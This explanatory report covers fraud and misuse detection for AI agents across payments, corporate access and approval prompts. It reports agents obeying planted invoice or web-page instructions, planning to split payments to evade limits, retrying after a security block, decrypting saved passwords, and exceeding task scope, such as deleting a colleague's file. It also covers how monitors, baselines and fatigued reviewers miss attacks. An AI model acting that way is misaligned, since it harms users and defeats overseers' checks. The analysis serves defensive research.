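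European law contains some of these assumptions. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires payment companies to check transactions against what is typical of the customer. A company can skip the extra proof of identity on a payment it considers low-risk, but only if it has found nothing unusual about the payer's spending, behavior, device or location. If a bank treats an agent's data center as the payer's location and flags it as abnormal, it would have to ask the customer for that proof even if the agent did exactly as it was told.

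If the bank judges what is typical from recent payments, then after a month of agent shopping, payments from that data center at 4 a.m. will look normal for this customer, and so will a thief's payments through the same agent service.

Freshfields suggests giving fraud systems more context, such as the customer's original instruction and the agent's identity token. The bank could then see from the instruction that the four dinner-party payments belong together. But the agent or its operator would have to supply the instruction, so the bank would also need a way to check that it is genuine.

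### Twenty kinds of fraud

Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, measured how well fraud checks work when agents pay without a person confirming each purchase. Both work at Gordon AI, which sells in this market, and the main system they tested is their own.

They began with records of 1,647 services that agents can buy, mostly for a cent or two, and 1,068 payments made through x402. In this system, a server replies to a request with a price, the agent pays before it receives anything, and nobody can reverse the payment afterwards. They used statistics from these records to generate artificial sessions, each containing a series of actions by one agent and its stated reasons for them. Some sessions were honest, and others contained one of twenty kinds of fraud.

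The researchers set their thresholds using only honest traffic, much as a website operator might set a limit at a percentile of normal use. They aimed to flag no more than 10% of honest sessions for review and block about 1%, regardless of how much fraud the system would catch. The system flagged 6.5% of new honest sessions, and 7.6% and 7.2% in two repetitions with newly generated agents.

| Type of fraud | Share of fraudulent sessions flagged |
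|---|---|
| The payment breaks a rule | False identity 100%; reused payment label 96%; over the spending limit 90%; too many payments too fast 11%; substituted payee 6%; purchase outside the permitted area 3% |
| Each payment looks acceptable but the pattern doesn't | Amounts that creep upward 89%; a large payment split into small ones 53%; one service passed off as another 6%; rotating payees 0% |
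| A genuine seller takes too much | Charging again for retries 100%; adding costs step by step 43%; charging some buyers more 6%; delivering a cheaper version 4%; overcharging 3%; invented fees 0% |
| The agent itself goes wrong | Planning to evade a limit 72%; acting against its stated intent 59%; obeying a planted instruction 38%; using a tool with a doctored description 35% |

The system did no better than chance on the eight kinds at 6% or below, flagging them no more often than honest sessions. The researchers included one of these, the cheaper version, as a control because none of the evidence in the test could reveal it.

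The system was hardly any better at catching velocity fraud. It flagged 4 of 37 such sessions, and with so few cases 11% is indistinguishable from 6.5%. The paper doesn't explain this result, but honest agents also often pay in quick succession, which may be why a threshold fitted to their traffic missed so much of the fraud.

The two perfect scores are less impressive than they look. Spotting a false identity only required comparing the claimed name with the authenticated one. The check that caught sellers charging for retries looks for duplicate payments, and it also flagged 410 of the 411 sessions in which an agent had paid twice by accident. Customers would want those payments flagged too, but the check can't distinguish fraud from accidental duplicates.

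Tools built for AI security also missed most of the fraud in which the agent goes wrong. Srivastava and Paul ran garak, a widely used scanner, on the agents' stated reasoning to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get an AI model to ignore its rules. It detected a standard jailbreak but none of the four kinds of fraud in this group. It also didn't flag the sentence "I'll split this into three payments to stay under the per-transaction limit". An AI model acting as a judge scored that sentence 0.95 out of 1, but it caught only 26% of the four kinds on average and wrongly flagged 13.3% of honest sessions.

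### Why an overcharge passes as a normal price

Suppose a seller quotes 1 cent and charges 1.3 cents. It would pass identity checks because it has the right web address, uses the right payment address and delivers what it promised. The bank or wallet could compare the charge with the quote, but honest sellers sometimes charge more than they quote too. In the test's honest traffic, 14.6% of purchases cost over 15% more than the quote, 4.8% cost over 45% more, and the largest increase was 110%. The dishonest sellers added between 15% and 70%, which is within the range of honest increases.

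A threshold of 15% above the quote would catch all the overcharges, but it would also flag 14.6% of honest purchases. If 10 in every 1,000 purchases were overcharged, the operator would get about 155 flags, and only 10 would be for actual overcharges. To stay within the 10% review budget, the system allowed prices up to 45% above the quote, and it flagged only one of 36 overcharged sessions.

The tolerance is probably only part of the explanation. If the sellers had spread their overcharges evenly between 15% and 70%, nearly half would have exceeded 45%. But the system combines several checks into one score, so a price alarm alone may rarely flag a session.

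The researchers had a good reason to combine the seven checks, which together flagged 47% of honest traffic when each was allowed to flag 10%. Independent errors would give 52%, so the checks overlapped only a little. Allowing more false alarms helped unevenly. The system caught 26% of attacks when the limit on false alarms was 1%, 44% when it was 5% or 10%, and 69% when it was 20%.

Limits based on each agent's own spending worked much better. They produced the scores of 89% to 96% on spending over the limit, reused payment labels and gradually rising amounts. A 5-cent payment may be routine for one agent and ten times the usual amount for another, so a single limit suits agents poorly, as it did the office workers Barman and colleagues studied. But the benchmark doesn't measure how much worse a single limit would do, because the researchers designed the traffic so that no fixed amount could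 separate honest payments from excessive ones.

Individual limits also have weaknesses. A new agent has no history, and blocking every agent without one would block every new customer. A seller can also raise prices slowly until the agent's normal spending includes the overcharge. Srivastava and Paul think the most promising addition is a record of each seller's prices from outside the transaction, because a seller could distort that record only by changing its advertised price for everyone.

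### A dollar to check less than a cent

The median payment in Gordon AI's records was $0.007. Srivastava and Paul assume that having a person review a flagged item costs $1, as much as 143 typical payments. At that price, running their system on the test traffic cost $138, including $123 for reviews, to protect $18 of payments. Even at 10 cents per review, the system would cost 1.3 times as much as the payments it protected.

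The problem disappears for larger purchases. If each review costs $1, the system breaks even when the median payment is around 5 cents. When the median is above 50 cents, most of the cost comes from fraud that gets through, as it does in an ordinary fraud department. Muse's average purchase is more than $200, so a bank could easily afford to have someone review one.

For tiny payments, the researchers conclude that a person should review an agent only after enough evidence has built up against it, but they don't say how much is enough. This rule could miss a seller who overcharges each of a million agents by 0.2 cents. The seller would make an extra $2,000, but no single agent would lose enough to justify a review.

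The results are a rough guide at best. The sessions are artificial and based on payments from six agents, one of which made 81.6% of the payments. Each kind of fraud had about 30 cases, so the percentages could be off by up to 19 points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish 96% from 3%, but not 35% from 53%. The same people wrote both the attacks and the detectors.

There is little evidence from real payments for comparison. In *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, Ogunsusi (2026), who works on fraud risk at American Express, tested another system in a simulation with synthetic transactions and invented agents. Ogunsusi notes that the system still needs testing on real transactions and agents.

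### Five payments or a hundred euros

In the EU, a customer who pays online normally has to prove their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. The Commission's regulation lets a bank skip this check for a remote payment of up to €30. The bank must cap the payments made since the last check, either at €100 in total or at five payments.

For a person who spends about €20 at a time, the two caps are much the same, because five payments of €20 come to €100. For an agent that pays 0.7 cents at a time, they differ by a factor of almost 3,000:

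- Five payments come to 3.5 cents. At one payment a second, the agent would need its owner's proof again within seconds.
- €100 covers about 14,000 payments. At the same speed, the agent could work for nearly four hours.

The example uses the payment size from x402 and assumes a cent is worth the same in both currencies. The cap on the total still limits the customer's loss to roughly what lawmakers accepted, but the cap on the count would interrupt an agent making legitimate payments over very small sums. The two caps set similar limits only because of what people usually buy.

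Banks have other ways to ask for proof less often. The regulation lets a customer put a seller on a list of trusted payees, or give one proof for a batch of payments with a fixed total and named payees. Both options suit an agent that always buys from the same few suppliers, but they are little help to one that is supposed to look for new sellers.

The EU will soon have a chance to change the caps. Under the agreed text of the new payments law (Council of the EU, *Council's position in view of the adoption of the proposal*, 2026), the European Banking Authority will have a year from the law's entry into force to draft new exemptions, which it may base on the amount, how often payments recur, or both. The Council adopted its position on October 29 by 27 votes to none, but Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) noted that Parliament still had to vote and the text was not yet law. If the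 authority keeps a cap on the number of payments, it will have to decide whose payments count toward it.

### What a signed mandate can prove

A payment mandate is a digitally signed record of what a customer has allowed an agent to buy. Google published a design for one, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. Visa and Mastercard had announced tokens for agents that April. A token is a substitute card number for a particular agent to use, with limits the customer can set.

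In Google's original design, a purchase made while the customer is away works roughly like this:

1. The customer tells the agent to buy running shoes for up to $120 by Friday. The customer's device signs these terms, which form the intent mandate.
2. The agent finds a pair for $95, and the shop signs a list of the items and the total price.
3. The agent sends the payment along with a notice that an agent was involved, so that the bank can take this into account.
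4. If there is a dispute later, the bank can compare the purchase with what the customer signed.

If the customer is present, they also sign the final list, which then serves as a cart mandate for that exact purchase.

Signed terms turn some hard detection problems into simple comparisons. If the agent pays $150, or pays someone other than the shop that signed the list, the bank can see the mismatch without guessing what is normal for this customer. Srivastava and Paul expect a similar benefit from any checkout system that fixes a quote before money moves, because a bank could compare the order with the quote and the amount taken with the amount approved.

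But a mandate leaves much of the benchmark's fraud undetected. The shop can charge this customer $95 for shoes it sells to others for $80, include an invented $10 fee in the total it signs, or send a cheaper pair. A fake shop can sign a list as easily as a real one. Hidden text on a web page can also persuade the agent to choose the worst shoes under $120, and the purchase would still fit the mandate.

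The broader the mandate a customer gives an agent, the fewer purchases it rules out. A customer who approves one pair of shoes at one shop has little use for an agent, but a signed mandate to spend up to $500 a month on household needs fits almost any purchase.

Broad mandates also fit poorly with European law. A customer's proof of identity for an online payment must apply to a specific amount and payee, and changing either invalidates it. A mandate such as "up to $120 from any shop" specifies neither. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the EU has no special regime for agent payments, so they must meet the existing requirements. Another law firm, Freshfields, suggests using short-lived tokens to show that the customer gave proof earlier, but adds that no current rule explicitly covers proof given by something other than a person.

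Prepaid wallets are a cruder option. An agent with a €50 balance can't lose more than €50, even if every check fails.

### Who bears the loss?

*Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covers a joint warning that banks issued in September. 金融界's *美银等多家银行警告：“AI 代购”或增加诈骗、欺诈和数据隐私泄露风险* (2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters report on the warning, names NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB and Capital One among the banks. The banks worried that agents might ask customers for card details and type them into shopping sites, or steer customers toward ways of paying that offer weaker protection. They wanted agents' involvement in a purchase to be disclosed. They also found that customers didn't know whether they would be protected, or whom to ask for help, if something went wrong.

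Banks have an interest here, since they may have to pay the refunds and they compete with other payment methods. But customers have good reason to be unsure. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, from the British security think tank RUSI, gives the example of a very small business whose agent pays routine invoices under £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details. The agent follows them, and the owner never sees or approves the payment.

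British law offers two routes to a refund, and neither clearly applies:

- Banks must refund payments that the customer didn't authorize. But a customer can consent in advance, and this owner did tell the agent to pay invoices.
- Banks must also refund many customers, including very small businesses, whom a fraudster tricks into authorizing a transfer. But the rules speak of deceiving "a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived software.

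If the second route did apply, the sending and receiving banks would normally split the refund, so a £900 invoice would cost each of them £450. The scheme covers losses up to £85,000. Freshfields warns that if regulators treat agents the same way, banks' total exposure could be large because agents can pay so fast. It suggests that banks negotiate contracts to share the risk with agents' developers.

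Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, describes a two-part test of whether the customer authorized the agent to act and whether the payment stayed within the customer's limits. The test is easy to apply when a customer gives an agent £100 to spend and it spends £300. The agent has exceeded its limit, and the company that deployed it might bear some of the responsibility. The invoice is a harder case because the payment was under £1,000 and looked like a supplier's bill. The result depends on whether "pay our invoices" included paying them to a new account, which the owner probably never considered.

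A signed mandate could settle that if it listed the suppliers' account numbers. It would also protect banks from dishonest customers. Srivastava and Paul expect that where payments are reversible, the cheapest fraud will be to buy something and then claim that the agent acted without permission. Their benchmark doesn't include this kind of fraud, and they say no one can disprove such a claim today because nothing records what the customer delegated.

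Regulators have only begun to address payments by AI agents. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on December 7 that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies for agents were unfair. The EU's agreed text would make a payment company liable for a customer's loss if it failed to monitor the transaction, so a bank that exempted agents from its fraud checks to avoid false alarms could be liable for the resulting losses.

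How regulators assign losses will affect where banks set their thresholds. A bank that has to refund every customer whose agent was fooled has a reason to block more agents, including legitimate ones. If customers bear the loss, the bank has less reason to look for fraud it could catch. Dividing the loss according to the mandate seems fairer to me than either extreme, so the bank would pay when it lets through a payment that breaks the signed terms. The owner would still bear the £900 loss if the mandate said only to pay invoices under £1,000.

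## How can a company spot misuse when staff and agents share the same access?

The owner of that small business had at least told the agent what to pay, but employees seldom write down which files their agents may open. An agent on a work laptop can often open everything its user can, so a company has to rely on the pattern of access to detect data theft.

### What is normal for one employee?

To look for misuse by staff, companies record what each person usually does, called a baseline, and flag departures from it. Suppose an account manager opens 40 customer files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If the company sets her threshold three standard deviations above her average, it will flag any day she opens more than 70.

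A company can also compare an employee with people in similar jobs, which helps catch someone who has always taken too much data. *Beyond Zero*, Google's paper on corporate security, gives the example of an employee who opens six times as many files as their peers. *HBEE* (2026) notes that this method assumes misuse looks different from colleagues' ordinary work, and that nobody had seriously tested that assumption against AI-driven insiders.

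People often depart from their usual behavior for harmless reasons, such as changing projects or covering for each other. According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), detectors still produce far more false positives than analysts can review.

One odd day is weak evidence, so a detector can combine several signals. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this on a simulated company of 200 people. Each signal has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and raises the person's risk score *r*:

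new *r* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

Two signals of 0.5 raise the score from zero to 0.75, above the alert threshold of 0.7. The score halves every six hours if no new signals arrive.

Canale judged each detector by the share of attacks it found while raising no more than ten false alarms a day. Making the simulated company's systems ten times larger halved that share. The detectors missed thefts that involved only reading a lot of data until Canale added a separate baseline for each account, database table and hour.

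### How an agent moves the baseline

Suppose the account manager asks an agent to summarize every contract in her department, and it opens 2,000 files in an afternoon under her login. The company flags her, and an analyst investigates and finds an innocent explanation.

But that day is now in her record, and if the company calculates her threshold from the last 30 days, it raises the threshold from 70 files to more than 1,100. A thief with her password could then take 1,000 files a day without triggering an alert. If she uses the agent on ten of those days, the threshold rises to nearly 3,500. A baseline built on the median would barely change after one unusual day, but it would still rise if she used the agent on most days.

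Agents also raise the peer group's average. If three people in a group of ten each have agents that open 2,000 files a day, the average rises from 40 to 628, and a threshold of six times the average rises to nearly 3,800.

Canale's recommended version of the scoring gives less weight to rules that fire often, so alarms caused by agents could make misuse harder to detect even among staff who don't use them. A signal with a score of 1 has a weight of 0.91 if its rule fires once a day across the company, but only 0.1 if it fires 90 times. If agents caused those 90 alarms, an employee who had never used an agent would have to set off twelve such signals in quick succession to reach the alert threshold. Canale didn't simulate staff with agents, so this is only what the formula implies.

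### What agents have set off so far

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* has some of the best field evidence. It reports which of the security company's blocking rules coding agents triggered on customers' Windows computers during a week in June 2026. Counted by number of machines, 56.2% of the hits were for accessing stored passwords and similar secrets, and 28.8% were for running suspicious commands.

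OpenAI's Codex once tried to download the programming language Python from its official site using a Windows tool that intruders often use for downloads, and Sophos blocked the attempt. After several more attempts, Codex switched to another such tool, and Sophos blocked that too. Changing methods after a failure used to be a good sign of a human intruder.

Sophos had already adjusted a rule that was more than five years old because agents were writing commands in a style associated with malware. It thinks other rules should stay as they are. For example, an agent that decrypts passwords saved in a browser is doing something risky even if its user only wanted help with a website. Loosening rules can also let attacks go undetected. In Canale's simulation, tuning rules to ignore known harmless activity lost two-thirds of the detections on new types of attack.

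Sophos, which sells this kind of detection, didn't publish the number of machines or the share of agent sessions that triggered a rule. It says the change in what looks normal is "not large yet".

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that reads the logs coding agents keep, including the user's request, the agent's reasoning and the tools it used. One AI model screens each session and passes anything doubtful to a second, which can look up source code and company policy. After ten months the system covered more than 7,200 computers and 10,000 sessions a day.

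Of the sessions that reached human reviewers, 34% were real problems, 17% were real but harmless (mostly Uber's own security testers), and 49% were false alarms. Many of the false alarms came from agents analyzing large collections of code. So the system often flagged agents for reading a lot, even though its input included their stated reasons.

In a prepared test, the same system flagged none of 260 harmless tasks and caught 28 of 42 attacks. Zero false alarms in 260 tasks is still consistent with a false positive rate of about 1%. At 10,000 sessions a day, that rate would produce about 100 false alarms daily.

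Neither company measured a staff baseline before and after agents arrived, and nobody else seems to have published such a comparison.

### Google's plan to judge each action

*Beyond Zero* (May 2026) proposes judging a request less by where it comes from and more by what it would do. Since 2014 Google has used a model called BeyondCorp, which checks the user's identity and device before letting them into an application. According to the paper, three of that model's assumptions no longer hold: that the requester is human, that they act at human speed, and that the application is the right place to draw the boundary.

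Under the new design, the system makes a decision about each action on each piece of data. Fixed rules always apply. On top of them, a reasoning layer uses AI to assess who is asking, what they are working on and how sensitive the data is. Most of that work has to happen in advance because requests need quick answers. A slower analysis then looks for patterns across many actions, such as the employee with six times as many files.

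If a request looks risky, the system can issue a challenge, such as asking for a written reason, a manager's approval or a selfie. It can also impose a containment, which removes some or all of the employee's access. Some containments end when the employee passes a challenge, but others last until the security team has spoken to the employee and their manager.

The paper's main example is an internal agent called SalesGenie, which has permission to read sales reports:

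1. An employee's request leads SalesGenie to try to open a strategic planning document.
2. BeyondCorp would allow this, because the agent and the employee both have valid identities and permission to read sales reports.
3. The new system looks up the employee's job, which covers only financial-services customers in the Northeast. The employee also has a raised risk score after other requests that had little to do with that job.
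4. The document is in the most sensitive class, since someone could use it for insider trading. A rule requires a matching work assignment for such documents, and the employee has none.
5. The employee must confirm that they meant the agent to open the document, and then get approval from the team that owns it.
6. The employee fails the challenges. The slower analysis reviews their recent activity, and the system contains them.

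Google expects software to make nearly all containment decisions, with a tiny percentage going to a person.

A limit on volume would have been useless here, since SalesGenie requested only one document. The request stood out mainly because it broke the rule about work assignments, which would apply equally to a person. But that rule needs accurate records of who is working on what, and an employee who joined another team's project that morning might not be in them. The rule also wouldn't stop an agent from copying every file that belongs to its user's assignment. To catch that, the design relies on comparison with peers, which agents distort.

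The design also still relies partly on human speed as a baseline. In another example, an administrator who has been looking up answers to oddly basic questions carries out many operations in rapid succession, which the paper treats as a sign of help from an agent. The system stops the administrator and asks for a key touch. Rapid operations would be a poor warning sign at a company that encourages staff to use agents.

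The paper describes a design and a vision but gives no measured error rates. Those rates would have to be extremely low, because at ten million actions a second, wrongly challenging one action in a billion would still interrupt people 864 times a day.

### Should an agent have its own identity?

When an agent uses an employee's login, every later log records the agent's actions as the employee's, as *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out. The usual alternative is a service account, the kind of login that ordinary programs use. But according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), these accounts tend to have long-lived passwords and permanent permissions that nobody reviews.

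It recommends giving each agent an identity that lasts only minutes, along with a delegation that names the person the agent works for, the task, the tools it may use, where it may send data, a budget and an expiry time. If the agent passes work to another agent, it can pass on only permissions it already has.

The account manager's delegation might let the agent read up to 2,500 contracts before 5 p.m. but not send anything outside the company. Opening 2,000 contracts would then not look unusual, an attempt to open 30,000 would fail, and her own baseline would stay at 40. *SARC* (2026) also proposes that each log entry record who asked for an action, which agent carried it out and under whose authority.

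Giving agents separate identities adds to the many that a company already has to track. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites surveys that found several dozen machine identities for every employee in a typical company. An agent with broad permissions might also fetch a document that its user isn't allowed to see. The company can prevent this by requiring both the user and the agent to have permission.

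An agent's past behavior may be of little use as a baseline for spotting misuse. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that the same prompt can lead to different actions each time, so behavior doesn't show which agent is acting. A change of underlying model can also suddenly alter how an agent behaves, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises companies to verify the agent again when this happens. The limits in an agent's delegation don't depend on it behaving consistently.

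These methods cover only the agents a company knows about, and staff install others. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested ways to find such agents on a test computer. Two rules based on behavior alone flagged every ordinary program that acted like an agent. A detector that also checked which service a program was connecting to flagged none of those programs and found each of the 12 test agents in most runs. But when an agent ran only intermittently, the detector caught it in about one scan in three. An agent that decrypts saved browser passwords, as some did in the Sophos data, could also log in as its user even if the company had given it its own identity.

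### A key touch needs a finger

Requiring a person to touch a security key is a good step-up check against a thief in another country who has only a password. It works because someone has to be present, so it can also delay an overnight job, as an approval prompt does.

During the day the account manager is at her desk and can touch the key, but she may not know which of her agent's requests she is approving. SalesGenie's first challenge is better in this respect because it is about one document, although people may not read such challenges carefully when there are many.

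Google also imagines dropping the key touch for someone who logs in at the usual time and place. An agent on the account manager's laptop during office hours would meet both conditions.

### Thirty-five seconds from when?

A company that spots misuse still has to stop the agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, states that the company can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system that does this for the company's research jobs. If that system goes down, the models' output stops too.

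If an agent stops within 35 seconds of somebody giving the order, it can still copy up to 7,000 records in that time at 200 a second. It can copy many more before the order is given. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the times for a case in September. OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, and the company stopped the job two and a half hours later. An agent copying 200 records a second could have taken up to 216,000 before the review began.

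A company that uses somebody else's agent can't switch off the model, but it can cancel the agent's access. If the agent uses an employee's login, cancelling it locks out the employee too, so the security team may hesitate. Giving the agent a separate identity lets the team stop the agent alone. Short-lived credentials also limit the damage. If a credential expires after five minutes, the agent could copy at most another 60,000 records, even if nothing checks for cancellation before then.

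Uber's system collected logs once an hour, so a session could end long before anyone examined it. Li and colleagues found that by the time of an alert, passwords and keys had often already left the company. Uber therefore added a check that searches each prompt for passwords and keys and can block the prompt before it reaches the agent. Of 212 items it flagged, 206 were real credentials, a precision of 97.2%. This approach suits passwords and keys because many have a recognizable format, but it doesn't work for something like a customer contract, which looks the same whether it is being stolen or the agent has good reason to read it.

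## Can a person approve each action an agent takes?

Uber's password check can prevent a leak. An approval prompt is meant to do the same for any risky action by making the agent wait until a person approves it.

A permission prompt acts as a risk threshold, since only actions above some level of risk wait for approval. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can read and search a project's files freely but has to ask before it edits a file or runs most commands. Users can also move the threshold, because many prompts let them approve a command and stop being asked about similar ones. Anthropic explains that this choice carries over to later sessions on the same project. Someone who approves a test run this way also approves running tests the agent hasn't written yet.

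The hidden assumption is that prompts will be few enough for someone to read them.

### Eighteen seconds each

An agent that raises 200 prompts an hour leaves its user 18 seconds for each, if the user does nothing else. Someone running five such agents has 3.6 seconds. An agent usually stops at each prompt until the user answers, so careful review delays the work. If a proper answer takes a minute, those 200 prompts take three hours and twenty minutes, which gives the user a strong reason to click faster.

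People also tire. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action for the first *C* prompts and then gets steadily worse. After *n* prompts, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With *C* = 25, the share of dangerous actions the reviewer catches falls to half by the 50th prompt and to a fifth by the 65th, where it stays. In a set of 125 test actions, the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones when asked to review every action. Sending the reviewer only 64% of the actions reduced the share of dangerous ones that got through to 42%, even though some of them then ran without review.

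An attacker could exploit reviewers' fatigue. If the system requires approval for 88% of routine actions, a malicious action that comes after 50 harmless ones has a 40% chance of being approved. If it requires approval for 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the chance rises above zero. These results depend on Turan's assumptions about fatigue, which nobody has fitted to data from real reviewers.

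### How often people say yes

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August the figure was 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither post specifies which users or dates its figure covers. Both figures also exclude actions that users had already exempted from prompts. At some point, 62% of users had either turned prompts off or told the program to stop asking about a shell command.

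Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of them, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The analysis covered interactive sessions by people who had signed up since September 19, 2025. It was published five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. If so, experience explains only part of the increase.

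Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in. That may be right, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, so we can't infer from the interruptions how well they would notice danger.

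*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that poor user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command.

Even a clear approval prompt may not be enough, because it may not contain the information needed to judge the action, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. For example, emailing a spreadsheet to a supplier is harmless unless the agent pasted staff salaries into it ten steps earlier.

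### What drug alerts can teach

Hospitals have faced a similar problem for decades. When a doctor prescribes a drug on a computer, the software may show an alert about an allergy, a high dose or a clash with another drug, and the doctor can override it. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists or physicians then checked the overrides against guidelines and patient records, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate.

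Two of the studies show that the override rate alone is a poor measure of how often doctors wrongly dismiss alerts. In an intensive care unit, doctors overrode 93% of dose alerts, and 88.8% of those overrides were appropriate. In outpatient clinics, doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about doses for patients with poor kidney function, but only 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate. Doctors therefore wrongly overrode about 10 of every 100 alerts in the intensive care unit and 55 of every 100 in the clinics, even though the clinics had the lower override rate.

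Poor alerts can explain many overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* examined 382 alerts and found that only 28, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant. The researchers deliberately chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts was probably higher overall.

None of this shows whether the doctors read the alerts, since a doctor can override an alert without reading it and be right by luck. Doctors also know the patient and chose the drug themselves. An agent's user has to judge a command the agent chose, sometimes in code the user can't follow, so a high approval rate is probably weaker evidence of good judgment for agents than in a hospital.

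### Careful approval or habit?

Suppose an agent asks a user to approve 1,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous. A careful user rejects 18 of the dangerous actions and 12 harmless ones. A careless user rejects 30 at random. Both approve 97% of the actions, but the careful user blocks 90% of the dangerous ones, while the careless user blocks 3% of them on average.

To tell these users apart, a company needs to know which prompts were dangerous. It could have a second person examine a sample of approved actions, or check whether people spend longer on longer prompts. The most direct method is to plant dangerous prompts and count how many of them people catch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends tracking that number over time and comparing how often reviewers overrule the machine with how often it is known to be wrong.

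Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

That is strong evidence of inattention, at least among these testers. Fatigue seems to explain only part of it, because even fresh testers missed about five in six. Turan's simulated reviewer did better than that when completely exhausted. But the testers were working on someone else's project, so developers protecting their own files might do better. The testers who saw 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers.

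People are more likely to reject a request when it is worth reading. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual prompts. They may often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, but they presumably read it first.

A smaller study also had better results with fewer and plainer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who reviewed each action individually spent about 8 seconds on each and blocked 60% of those that went beyond the task. Allowing some of the other 40% may have been reasonable, since one of the seven actions was buying $12 of travel insurance that a traveler might want.

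### Can software answer the prompts?

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with an automated check. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. A quick filter checks each action that could do real damage. If the filter flags an action, an AI model reasons about it more carefully to decide whether to block it. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in Anthropic's internal traffic, and adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%. At 200 actions an hour, that is a wrong block about every 75 minutes.

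The share of bad actions that get through varies widely between tests. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated checks in the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code.

| Test | Bad actions allowed | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: real cases of its agents overstepping | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
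| Anthropic: the dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues: original requests | 54% to 93% | 10% to 37% |
| Yang and colleagues: same actions, with the limits written out | 8% to 26% | 2% to 3% |

The high error rates came mostly from missing instructions. Of the 143 out-of-bounds actions that Yang and colleagues recorded, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of projects but didn't say to delete only the user's own. The agent tried to delete a colleague's file, and the check approved it. A user who read the approval prompt might have recognized the colleague's name at once. Switching to a stronger AI model didn't reliably help, but when the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none tried to exceed them in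 384 runs.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions manually and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they were doing.

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI on his blog, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it would still have let through 11% of the planted commands. The evidence favors software over a person clicking through hundreds of prompts, but not over one who reads them carefully. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

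### Approving a class of actions in advance

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposed in July 2026 that an accountable person approve a class of actions in advance, with limits, instead of each action individually. The machine may then take any action in that class at full speed. The organization must be able to undo each action within a time it can tolerate. Someone audits a sample afterward and can stop the machine at any point. Actions outside the class need approval first, and the machine can't take them at all if they are too urgent to wait. For example, a security system might block a suspicious source of traffic without separate approval, provided the block expires automatically.

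Auditing a sample of an agent's actions takes far less attention than approving each one. An agent that takes 200 actions an hour takes 1,600 in an eight-hour day. If each review takes a minute, reviewing them all would take nearly 27 hours, while auditing 2% would take 32 minutes. If the actions are payments of less than a cent, even the 2% audit could cost more than the payments are worth.

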